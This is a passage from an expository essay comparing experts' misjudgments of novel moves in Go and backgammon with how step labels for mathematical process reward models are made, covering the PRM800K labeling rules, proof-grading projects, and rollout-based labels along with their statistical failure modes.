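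The way Silver and colleagues trained the value network makes this plausible. They generated 30 million games and took one position from each. In every game, the network that imitates humans played up to a random point, the program then made one random legal move, and a stronger network trained by self-play finished the game for both sides. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move, so its training data included millions of positions that followed moves people would rarely choose.

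Human judgment was still useful for guiding the search. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo searched better with the probabilities learned from humans than with those of the stronger self-play network, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. But labels that scored each move by the probability that an expert would play it would have misjudged move 37, giving it a score of 0.0001, about the same as a blunder.

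### How good the move was

AlphaGo won game 2, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo also won three of the other four games and a player that strong can survive a poor move. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls move 37 decisive and notes that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, and he made this judgment knowing the result of the game.

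Analysis by later programs is better evidence, because they can compare the move with its alternatives. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played "exactly the same move". The commentators who suspected a mistake were therefore wrong. But strong programs evaluate the position almost the same before the move and after Lee's reply, and some other moves were about as good, so the move did not decide the game, contrary to legend.

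The professionals had trouble judging the whole position as well as the one move. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was high from the midpoint of the game, when the commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in game 4, Lee was behind when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo's network had given the move a probability of one in ten thousand, the same as move 37. The Chinese champion Gu Li called it a divine move. AlphaGo answered badly but still rated itself well ahead for several moves before its estimate collapsed. Lee won the game, his only victory of the match.

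The search rule helps to explain the collapse, because AlphaGo also used it to decide which of Lee's replies to examine, and a reply with a very low P got few visits. The wedge can't have featured in much of the program's analysis before Lee played it, as a contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) reasoned. In game 2 the search had overcome the low probability that a human would play AlphaGo's own move, but it apparently did not do so for Lee's wedge.

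Yet the wedge was probably unsound. According to another post in the thread, Myungwan Kim and Haylee, two professionals commenting on the day of the game, could not find a way to make it work if AlphaGo answered correctly. Another contributor wrote that a reply one point away from AlphaGo's would have made the game much harder for Lee. AI Sensei's later review, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), supports this, showing that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78.

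A network trained on human games gave the same tiny probability to one move that stands up to later analysis and to another that seems to have had a refutation. The surprise of a move does not show whether it is sound. In *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis similarly observes that anyone can play an original move by playing at random. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and most of those that no expert would consider are bad.

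The outcome is misleading here too. A reward based only on who won would have credited move 78, because the opponent failed to find the refutation. Lee may still have been right to play it, since a losing player can do better with a complicated move whose refutation is hard to find than with a safe move that loses slowly.

### Backgammon openings

A self-taught program had already changed experts' minds two decades earlier. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that started with random settings and learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its evaluation of the previous position towards its evaluation of the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After training on 1.5 million games, one version lost a 40-game series to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

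In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board of 24 points according to dice. A piece alone on a point must start again if the opponent lands there, but the opponent can't land on a point held by two or more pieces. For decades, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot". They moved a single piece to their own 5-point, one of the most valuable points to hold, and hoped to cover it with a second piece next turn. The opponent hits that piece with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, which sets the player back 20 steps. The program TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to "split" the two pieces at the far end of the board, which makes it easier for them to escape or to secure a better point.

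Experts tested the disagreement with rollouts. A program plays the game out thousands of times from the position after each candidate move, with fresh dice each time, and the experts compare the average results. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that most players had since switched to splitting with a 4-1.

The two plays differ by only a few hundredths of a point per game, which helps explain how experts could be wrong for so long. A single game's result typically varies by about 1.3 points around its average, because some wins count double or triple. The average of 100 games is therefore uncertain by about 0.13 points (1.3/√100), far more than that difference. With 10,000 games the uncertainty falls to about 0.013. No player could have learned from experience which opening was better, so players who chose slotting were relying on argument and authority.

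Rollouts can be wrong too, because they measure how well a position turns out for the program playing it. If the program plays badly after slotting, slotting looks worse than it is. Rollouts by stronger programs still favour splitting with a 4-1, but they show the two plays to be about equal with a 2-1, so the experts' old move with that roll was not a mistake worth correcting.

### The early 3-3 invasion

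Go players made a similar change in how they play the corners. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. An opponent can invade beneath it at the 3-3 point and almost always survive, taking the corner. In exchange, the defender gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Teachers told students not to invade while the board was still nearly empty, because the wall is most useful when it faces open space.

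From early 2017, new versions of AlphaGo invaded at 3-3 within the first few moves. They also left out a pair of second-line moves that players had usually added to finish the sequence. Leaving these out gives the defender a weaker wall and lets the invader play elsewhere sooner. Experts' earlier verdict against the early invasion had been reasonable for the sequence people played, which gave the defender a stronger wall.

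Professionals soon copied the idea. The American Go Association quotes Redmond as saying that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games, "really likes to play the 3-3 points" and that its opening techniques had become popular with some young professionals. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, told Google DeepMind (2017) that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore".

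*AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan's commentary on games that AlphaGo played against itself, handles such moves more carefully. In one game, Fan assures readers that White's play at move 20 "is no misprint" and promises to return to it after explaining the opening. He describes another move as one that professionals would find soft. When he asked Gu and Zhou about an unusual early exchange, they said that it lost nothing. They did not treat it as bad just because they would not play it themselves.

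### What professionals learned from the programs

Individual examples can't show whether experts had been missing good moves in general. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a program much stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after each actual move and after the move the program would have made. These comparisons required 58 billion simulated game patterns. If the chance was 52% after the player's move and 54% after the program's, the player had given up two percentage points.

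The quality of professional moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after programs surpassed humans. Shin and colleagues also counted novel moves, those that had not appeared before in the recorded games. After AlphaGo, these moves became more frequent and, for the first time, were associated with higher quality.

This fits the idea that professional convention had excluded good moves, but the study can't show whether players invented the new moves or copied them from programs. From about 2017 professionals could practise with strong programs at home. A player who copies a program's move adds something new to the human record, and a similar program will rate it highly. The study compares periods and has no control group of professionals who went without the programs. Its results for the earlier years also suggest that professionals who distrusted new moves before 2016 lost little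 by doing so, since the new moves humans found for themselves were no better on average.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether experts can learn what they had been missing. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network computes a long list of internal numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for positions in the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with those for positions in an inferior line, and looked for a pattern, which they called a concept, that separated the two.

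The researchers kept only concepts that were novel and teachable. A concept was novel if the patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better than the patterns in human games did. It was teachable if another network, after training on example positions, chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions that involved the same concept.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They had no verbal explanation of the concepts and had to work them out from the moves.

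The study had only four players. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. AlphaZero's choice served as the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Still, the grandmasters could apparently follow at least some of the moves they had failed to find. An expert's first verdict on an unfamiliar move may therefore reflect the examples the expert has seen more than what the expert can understand.

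### Why a proof is different

Experts lost these arguments because the rules of a game determine who won, whatever experts think of the moves. A program can therefore play millions of games without asking an expert to judge any move. Reasoning has a similar check only where a final answer can be compared with a key or where software can verify the proof. Letting such results overrule step labels is one possible remedy for false rejections. For an ordinary written proof, referees have only the argument to judge, and no later result can show that they were wrong.

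Judging a move also differs from judging a step in a proof. In practice, a move is better or worse than its alternatives, often by a percentage point or two in win probability, and its merit can depend on the opponent. Experts who called move 37 a mistake were making a claim about its utility, not its validity. An invalid step in a proof remains invalid even if nobody objects to it.

Errors also have different consequences in Go and in proofs. A Go player can make several poor moves and still win, so a program can try a strange move and learn from what happens. Move 78, for example, won a game although it probably had a refutation. A proof fails if its conclusion depends on a single invalid step, even if every referee misses the error.

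## What human labelers are told to mark as wrong

A written argument has no final score, so some AI developers have paid people to judge its steps one at a time. Unlike Gordan or the Go commentators, these labelers follow written instructions, so a labeler's own mistake can be distinguished from a rejection the developer asked for. The instructions for PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI released in 2023, required labelers to mark some correct steps as wrong.

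### The rules for PRM800K

The steps came from solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Labelers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so a correct step gets the same label as a false one if it is inappropriate in context, unreasonable, or contains a computation that is not easy to verify.

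The distinction between positive and neutral mattered less. Lightman and colleagues got their best results when they counted neutral steps as positive in scoring solutions. A valid step could therefore avoid a penalty if it looked pointless, but not if it was hard to verify.

OpenAI published the labelers' full instructions along with the data. In the second phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, the three ratings were called Great, Okay and Bad. Labelers were to spend no more than about 30 seconds verifying a step, or somewhat longer if they were rusty in that area of mathematics. They could use a calculator and look up theorems. If they felt they needed paper and pencil, they were to mark the step Bad, on the grounds that the writer had not explained it well enough. If a step relied on a theorem that a quick search confirmed, it could still be Great, but if the theorem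 was more obscure, the step was Bad.

Under these rules, labelers gave the same mark to a step they could not follow or found unjustified as to one that was false. They could choose a fourth rating, Unsure, but OpenAI asked them to use it sparingly, for cases the instructions did not cover. The instructions did cover steps that were too hard to verify, so labelers who followed them had no reason to rate those steps Unsure.

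Labelers seem to have worked at a pace close to the time limit. In one example record printed by OpenAI, a labeler gave seven ratings in 4 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 40 seconds each. The solution ended at an ordinary mistake, a step that equated 200,000 with 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000.

A Great step also had to be something "a smart human might try". OpenAI allowed a step to be Great even if its direction later failed, because the model should learn to recover from such attempts. But labelers were to mark a step Bad if it attempted something unreasonable for the problem, and what seems reasonable to a person depends on the methods they have seen. Multiplying both sides of 2x + 3 = 7 by x is correct and easy to verify, but its rating would depend on whether the labeler could imagine a smart person doing it.

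The instructions did allow one kind of risky step. In a sample solution to x² + x = 0, the writer notes that if x is not 0, one can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0, and then answers x = −1. OpenAI told labelers to accept the division, because nothing in it is false, and to mark the final answer Bad, because the writer forgot the case x = 0. A labeler who rejected every division by something that may be zero would have wrongly marked the division as the error.

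### How OpenAI collected the labels

Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer to each problem but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one path. Labelers therefore could not reject an unfamiliar step merely because it departed from a reference solution. If an unfamiliar method reaches the correct answer, a labeler who doubts one of its steps also has a reason to look again.

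In the second phase, however, OpenAI picked solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from its current process reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. Labelers therefore usually knew that a solution contained an error, and it would be easy to suspect an unfamiliar step. Suppose a ten-step solution has a wrong answer, and a labeler has confirmed the first three steps but cannot confirm the fourth. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the remaining seven steps, the chance that it is in the fourth is only one in seven. An unfamiliar step may be more likely to be wrong than the others, but the labeler had to mark it Bad regardless of that probability.

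This way of picking solutions could also have kept some techniques away from the labelers. OpenAI retrained the process reward model between rounds of labeling. If the model had learned from early labels to give a rare technique low scores, solutions using it would have ranked lower in later rounds, and labelers would have had fewer chances to correct the model.

Labelers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep costs down and to simplify the comparison with outcome rewards. If labelers rejected a valid step, nobody judged the later steps, even if one of them would have shown what the rejected step was for. Any real mistake further on also went unlabeled. But the rule limited the effect of a wrong rejection, because the valid steps after it did not get negative labels.

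Before the second phase, each labeler took a screening test of 30 questions for which researchers had marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time, and kept testing them as they worked. Such a test can identify labelers who habitually reject unfamiliar valid steps only if it includes such steps and the researchers have recognized them as valid. If the researchers also kept to the 30-second limit, a labeler who spent ten minutes confirming an obscure step and then marked it Great would have lost points.

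### A correct solution that fails

Pascal's triangle is the triangle of numbers in which each entry is the sum of the two above it. Row 6, for instance, is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1. Suppose a problem asks how many entries in row 100 are even but not divisible by 4, and a model writes:

1. In binary, 100 is 1100100.
2. By a known theorem, the number of such entries in row n is b · 2^(s−1), where s is the number of 1s in the binary form of n and b is the number of places where a 1 is directly followed by a 0.
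3. Here s = 3 and b = 2, so the answer is 2 · 2² = 8.

Suppose the theorem is true and the answer is right, but the theorem appears only in specialist papers and a quick search does not find it.

A PRM800K labeler would mark step 1 Great. Step 2 is correct, but the labeler can't see this in 30 seconds. The formula works for row 6, since the binary form of 6 is 110, so s = 2 and b = 1, and the formula gives 2, which matches the two 6s in that row. But one row doesn't prove a theorem about all rows, and testing more rows needs paper, so the instructions require the labeler to mark step 2 Bad. Labeling then stops, step 3 gets no label, and the data file records that the labeler "found_error". The written rule makes no exception for the correct answer on the labeler's screen, though seeing it might tempt a sympathetic person to let step 2 pass.

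Now suppose the model replaces step 2 with three steps:

- Kummer's theorem states that the number of times 2 divides entry k of row n (counting from zero) equals the number of borrows when one subtracts k from n in binary.
- The entries in question need exactly one borrow. It happens where n has a 0 and k has a 1, and it stops there only if the next digit to the left is 1 in n and 0 in k.
- The number 1100100 has two places where a 1 is followed by a 0. For each, k can have either digit at the other two 1s of n and must have 0 everywhere else, which gives four choices.

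That makes 2 · 4 = 8 entries again. Kummer's theorem is easy to find, and a labeler with mathematical training can check each of the other steps in about half a minute. The solution uses the same idea as before, but now it should pass. So the PRM800K rules allow unfamiliar mathematics as long as the writer breaks it into pieces that the labeler can confirm quickly.

### Judges who may say they are out of their depth

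A later project, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), kept the rule against obscure theorems but treated a judge's ignorance differently. It collected verdicts on 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each whole proof correct or incorrect.

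INSAIT, the research institute in Sofia that helped run the project, set out the judges' instructions in *How to Use the Grading Tool*. A proof fails if it cites a theorem that the judge cannot immediately find online, omits long algebra, or calls a step trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious. The models' prompt also included a warning that using a little-known result from a research paper would earn a grade of zero.

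The first version of the Pascal's triangle solution would fail here too. The project had reason to be strict about citations. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, many of them unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed to be stuck. A judge who accepted every confident reference would have accepted these citations.

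A judge who lacked the knowledge needed to assess a solution could tick a box marked "Out-of-Depth", and the system would pass the proof to someone else. INSAIT gives the example of a judge who doesn't know the rigorous definitions needed for a problem about limits and would take too long to learn them. The box was not meant for judges who had failed to look up a well-known theorem. With this option, a fully explained proof in an unfamiliar field is delayed when it would otherwise probably be wrongly rejected. A proof that only cites a theorem can still be rejected if the judge can't find the theorem, however much the judge knows.

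Judges could also decline to grade an extremely long and tedious solution, and nobody else then had to grade it. A model trained on the resulting labels would be neither penalized nor rewarded for such a proof. That is better for an unusual method than a false rejection, but the model still learns nothing from the method's success.

Unlike the PRM800K labelers, the judges had a reference solution where one existed. INSAIT warned them that it might contain mistakes and told them to accept any valid proof. Even so, seeing one solution may have made a different one harder to follow. After several hundred proofs, the project also began to show judges a list of possible problems compiled by an AI model, which was instructed to flag any citation of a non-standard theorem, even one it considered justified. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with the judges' before and after this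 change and found no significant difference in how often they agreed. This is some evidence that the list did not bias the judges in general, but they could have judged rare techniques more harshly without changing the overall agreement rate.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability p, and the errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. But the calculation misses errors both judges make for the same reason. If both reject a valid proof because neither can find its main theorem, they count as agreeing.

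### Annotators with ninety minutes

The annotators for *Hard2Verify*, the 2025 test set of competition-level proofs, had no rule against obscure theorems. When a step relied on an outside result, they had to confirm that the result's assumptions held and that the writer had stated and applied its conclusion correctly. They also had a reference solution and were reminded that it might not be the only valid approach.

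The annotators also had far more time. Grading a response took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours. With 1,860 steps in 200 responses, that comes to nearly ten minutes per step, roughly twenty times the PRM800K limit. Annotators could search the internet, run programs and consult language models, and three rounds of review followed. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

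With these resources, an annotator would probably accept the bare citation in the Pascal's triangle solution. The annotator could confirm what the solution needs by having a computer list row 100 and count the eight entries, and would then have time to find the theorem or derive it from Kummer's theorem.

The standard was still strict about missing justification. For one olympiad problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out between whole numbers. The theorem is famous, but the annotators rejected the step because it ignored one of the possible cases. They also objected that it didn't specify the estimate the argument needed. When a writer claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", annotators had to work out whether it did. PRM800K instead required the writer to show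 that work, since labelers were supposed to mark a step Bad if they needed paper to check it.

Hard2Verify is harsher on later steps. Annotators had to mark every step that depended on an incorrect one as incorrect too, even if its own logic was sound. This is reasonable when the first rejection is right, but a mistaken rejection causes sound steps after it to be marked wrong as well. An annotator who rejected Heegner's line about α would also have had to reject the sound lines that depended on it. A PRM800K labeler would have stopped at the line about α and left those later lines unlabeled.

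### What the labels measure

A positive label in these projects means that a particular labeler confirmed the step or proof with the time and tools the project allowed. A negative label may mean that the labeler found an error, or only that they could not confirm the step. Lightman and colleagues regard rewarding steps that people endorse as a safety advantage, but a model trained on the labels cannot distinguish the two kinds of negative label, so it learns to predict which steps the labelers would confirm.

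This probably did little harm to PRM800K. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that many of the labelers were doctoral students in mathematics and physics, while the problems were at high-school level. Such labelers already know most of the techniques a solution is likely to use, so a step they couldn't confirm in half a minute was more often wrong or badly explained than valid but unconventional.

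A writer can still get a new method accepted by explaining it in more detail, but each extra step lowers the total when the step scores are multiplied. At 0.98 per step, the five-step solution about Pascal's triangle scores 0.90. A solution that needs forty short steps to justify a new method scores only 0.45, even if all forty are valid, so it would rank below a shorter solution that relies on familiar theorems.

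Labelers will probably fail to confirm more valid steps as the problems get harder. When asked whether the approach would extend to proofs, Lightman said it suits them in principle, because labelers can check steps without a final answer. But he thought it would be difficult to find labelers for olympiad problems, because people who can follow the solutions are scarce and expensive.

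## Step labels computed from attempts to finish the solution

Skilled labelers are scarce, so developers also label steps without a human reader. They take a problem with a known final answer, cut a solution off after some step, and have a language model, called the completer, try to finish it. If the completer can reach the right answer from there, the step counts as good. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labeled about 440,000 solutions this way, and many later projects adopted the method.

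### From rollouts to a label

To label the fourth step of a solution, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete everything after the fourth step and give the completer the problem and the four remaining steps.
2. Let the completer finish the solution K times. Its choice of words is partly random, so these rollouts differ. Projects often use K = 8 or K = 16.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the known answer.
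4. Turn the number of correct answers into a label. The hard label is "right" if at least one rollout succeeds and "wrong" if none does. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of three attempts to finish the solution (rollouts) succeed. The soft label is therefore 0.67 and the hard label is "right". Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

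The method can accept steps that labelers had to reject under the PRM800K rules. In the Pascal's triangle solution, for example, a completer that applies the formula from the obscure theorem only has to count binary digits and multiply. It would probably reach 8, so the theorem would get the label "right". The theorem would get the same label if its formula were false in general but happened to give 8 for row 100.

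A completer can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that factors 133 as 13 × 10, although 133 is 7 × 19. A strong completer found that these factors lead to fractions, tried others and reached the right answer, while a weak completer carried on with 13 and 10 and failed. The step's hard label would therefore depend on which completer was used.

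So the label measures a completer's chance of success from a given point, which is closer to a step's usefulness than to its validity. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that a model trained on such labels is a value model, like the network that predicted the winner for AlphaGo. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites work suggesting that a step's correctness and its estimated future success "could be orthogonal".

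### The chance that every rollout fails

If each rollout from a valid step reaches the right answer with probability p, then all K rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, in which case the hard label marks the step as wrong.

| Success chance of one rollout (p) | Chance that 8 rollouts all fail | Rollouts needed to bring this under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 59 |
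| 0.01 | 92% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

Eight rollouts are plenty for a valid step that the completer usually finishes. But if each rollout has only a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), all eight fail about two times out of three, and the valid step is rejected. Reducing that to below 5% takes 59 rollouts per step. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 hours of processor time on eight rollouts for each of nearly a million steps. At the same rate, 59 rollouts per step would take about 170,000 hours. If the completer cannot continue a method at all, p is close to zero, and even 59 rollouts will rarely produce a correct solution.

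Soft labels have the same problem. Their average value is p, the probability that a rollout succeeds, so extra rollouts from a valid step with p = 0.05 only bring the label closer to 0.05. Requiring more than one success rejects more valid steps. At p = 0.2, eight rollouts include at least one success 83% of the time, but at least two only 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that higher ones gave worse process reward models. They recommend accepting a step after a single success.

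An unfamiliar step does not always have a low p, because the completer need not continue in the same style. After a student has multiplied 2x + 3 = 7 by x, a completer can return to the original equation and solve it in the usual way. The new step then gets a good label even though the completer never used it. A valid unfamiliar step is most likely to get a bad label when the completer can neither continue the new method nor solve the problem by an old one, and those are the problems for which a new method would be most valuable.

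Some projects reduce the number of rollouts in a way that makes a false rejection more harmful. Luo and colleagues use binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. They test the middle step, move to the second half if any rollout succeeds and to the first half if none does, and repeat. They state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives.

Suppose a sixteen-step solution has its only error in step 14. Step 5 introduces a valid method, but the completer can't finish the solution with it until step 12, when only routine work remains. The search tests step 8, where every rollout fails, then step 4, where some succeed, then steps 6 and 5, where all fail. It records step 5 as the first error and never finds the one in step 14. A test at step 12 would have succeeded, giving some evidence that step 5 was sound. Even testing every step in order may not help, because Zhang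 and colleagues discarded all steps after the first one labeled wrong.

### How rollout labels compare with human labels

The labels are fairly accurate on easy problems. The hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*, computed from four rollouts per step, matched human judgment on 86% of the steps checked from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on steps from PRM800K, using eight rollouts and seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The hard labels agreed with the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement did not increase with size. The completer with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while one with 1.5 billion, trained specially for mathematics, reached 66.5%.

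*Athena* reports higher accuracy on 50 problems from PRM800K, also with eight rollouts. A weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and a strong one's 83.4%. The two studies used different samples of steps and mostly different models, so neither study gives a general accuracy rate for the method. The human labels can also be wrong. If a labeler marked an obscure but valid step Bad and a rollout succeeded from it, the comparison counts the rollout label as the mistake.

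Many of the disagreements were false acceptances. Xie and colleagues had an AI judge look for rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step under test, and counted these as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose for all seven completers, with the highest reaching 71.0%. But this change can only turn a "right" label into "wrong", so it can't fix the label of a valid step that was marked wrong.

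Xie and colleagues give a routine conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 as an example of a false rejection. A process reward model trained on rollout labels scored it 40 out of 100, while their improved model scored it 89. As printed, the line has a 1 where a 2 belongs, so the low score may be partly deserved. If this is a false rejection, the rejected technique was a familiar one. A completer can fail after an ordinary step because it makes a mistake later.

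*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined when such failures happen. The researchers used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. Four completers each attempted every question 16 times from the beginning. Ding and colleagues call the share of correct answers the completer's self-confidence, though it doesn't measure belief. The completers then tried to finish each solution eight times from each step, and the researchers compared the first step from which every attempt failed with the first error marked by people.

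Labels that placed the error too early clustered on questions that the completer rarely solved. The table above predicts this pattern, because a completer that seldom solves a question from the beginning will often have a low p even after a valid step. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late clustered on questions it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake and still succeed. A stronger completer can thus reduce false rejections while adding false acceptances.

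Yang and colleagues measured how much step labels depend on the choice of completer. They trained two models of similar size on the same data and had both label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in long solutions. Since a step is either valid or not, one label must be wrong wherever the two differ. The completers' average error rate is therefore at least 10.5%, and higher if both mislabeled any of the same steps.

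None of these studies sorts steps by how common their technique is, so they can't show how much worse unconventional steps fare. The closest to direct evidence is a remark by Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They compared rollout results with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K and suggest that some correct steps cause slight disruptions "due to unconventional reasoning", but they don't report how many.

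### What the repairs do to a rare valid step

Most proposed methods for cleaning up rollout labels improve the resulting process reward models on average. Valid steps that use a rare technique are a harder test of these methods. Suppose a rollout from such a step has probability p = 0.05 of reaching the correct answer. With eight rollouts per step, 66% of these steps will be wrongly rejected because every rollout fails.

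Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and an AI judge agree on where its first error is. This filter kept about 40% of their 860,000 samples, and a model trained on those samples found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. For the rare technique, the filter's effect depends on how often the judge rejects valid steps, assuming that each step is treated separately and that the judge's mistakes are independent of the completer's. If the judge rejects 20% of the valid steps, the filter keeps 13% of them with the label "wrong" (0.66 × 0.20) and 27% with the label "right" (0.34 × 0.80), so the share of false rejections among the kept labels falls from 66% to 33%. The share stays at 66% if the judge rejects half of the valid steps and rises to 89% if it rejects 80%.

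The filter therefore helps a technique only if the judge accepts more than half of its valid uses. This calculation favors the filter because it assumes that the completer and judge make errors independently. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models for both, and models with similar training may well be unfamiliar with the same methods.

The filter in *Athena* replaces the judge with a second completer and keeps a step only if a weak and a strong completer give it the same hard label. On PRM800K, this raised label accuracy to 94.1% among the steps kept. But if neither completer can continue a valid method, both label the step wrong and the filter keeps it. If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 for the weak completer and 0.05 for the strong one, both reject a valid step 61% of the time and both accept it less than 3% of the time. About 96% of the labels kept for such steps are therefore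 false rejections.

Xie and colleagues also use the process reward model to correct its own training labels. After a first round of training, they compare each label with the model's score for that step. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This makes sense for a common technique, because if most uses of it are labeled "right" and one is labeled "wrong" by bad luck, the model will probably score that one highly too, and the correction will remove the mistake.

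When attempts very rarely succeed, the same rule replaces correct labels and keeps wrong ones. At p = 0.01, eight rollouts give the label 1 to about 8% of valid steps and 0 to the rest. Suppose the model learns to score every use of the technique at this average, 0.08. The labels of 0 differ from the score by only 0.08, so the rule keeps them. The labels of 1 differ by 0.92, so the rule replaces them with 0.08. The technique's average label then falls from 0.08 to 0.006. The rule removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones, in the sense used earlier for checkers.

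Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, worked with 565,000 solutions to problems that involve images, with 16 rollouts per step. They regard a step labeled "right" after only a few successful rollouts as a likely "pseudo-positive", and their analysis treats it much like a mislabeled step. But their formal definition calls a step reliable if a single rollout has a high enough chance of success, so even a valid step is a pseudo-positive if that chance is 0.05.

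In practice Li and colleagues do not relabel these steps. They rank whole solutions and train on the highest-ranked ones, using the score

(m(1 − m) + 0.05) · R

Here m is the share of steps labeled "right", and R is the average success rate of those steps. The first factor is larger for solutions that mix good and bad steps, and R is larger when the completer often succeeds from the steps labeled "right". Two solutions might each have nine steps labeled "right" and one labeled "wrong". If the good steps in the first succeed 85% of the time, its score is 0.14 × 0.85 = 0.12. If the good steps in the second use an unfamiliar method and succeed in 2 of 16 rollouts, its score is 0.14 × 0.125 = 0.02, and it will probably drop out of the training set.

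Dropping a solution is milder than penalizing it, but the formula makes an exception when every attempt from every step fails. Li and colleagues then set R to 1, which gives a score of 0.05, as high as that of a solution whose every step succeeds in all 16 attempts. A valid solution that the completer can't finish from any step could therefore stay in the training set with all its steps labeled "wrong".

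Their own experiments are evidence against also relabeling the rare successes. When they required more than one success in 16 for the label "right", and then more than two, both models they trained got worse at finding errors. They conclude that stricter cutoffs "can mislabel hard cases as negatives". This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings.

Treating the counts more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both the chance of success after a step and how far to trust that prediction. Such a model can treat one success in 16 attempts as a noisy observation. But if a completer never succeeds after a certain technique, the count is 0 out of 16 every time. Because the counts don't vary, training rewards the model for giving the step a low score with high reliability.

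Other repairs compare the completer's success rate after the step with its success rate from the beginning. Sun and colleagues divide the first rate by the second and label the step "right" if the ratio is above 0.5. If the completer solves the question 5% of the time from the beginning and 5% of the time after a valid step, the ratio is 1 and the step passes. (This example ignores that they also weight the rollouts by how probable the completer finds their text.) They also sample more on hard questions, continuing until more than ten rollouts from the beginning have succeeded. At a 5% success rate, this takes over 200 rollouts, which are very unlikely to all fail by chance.

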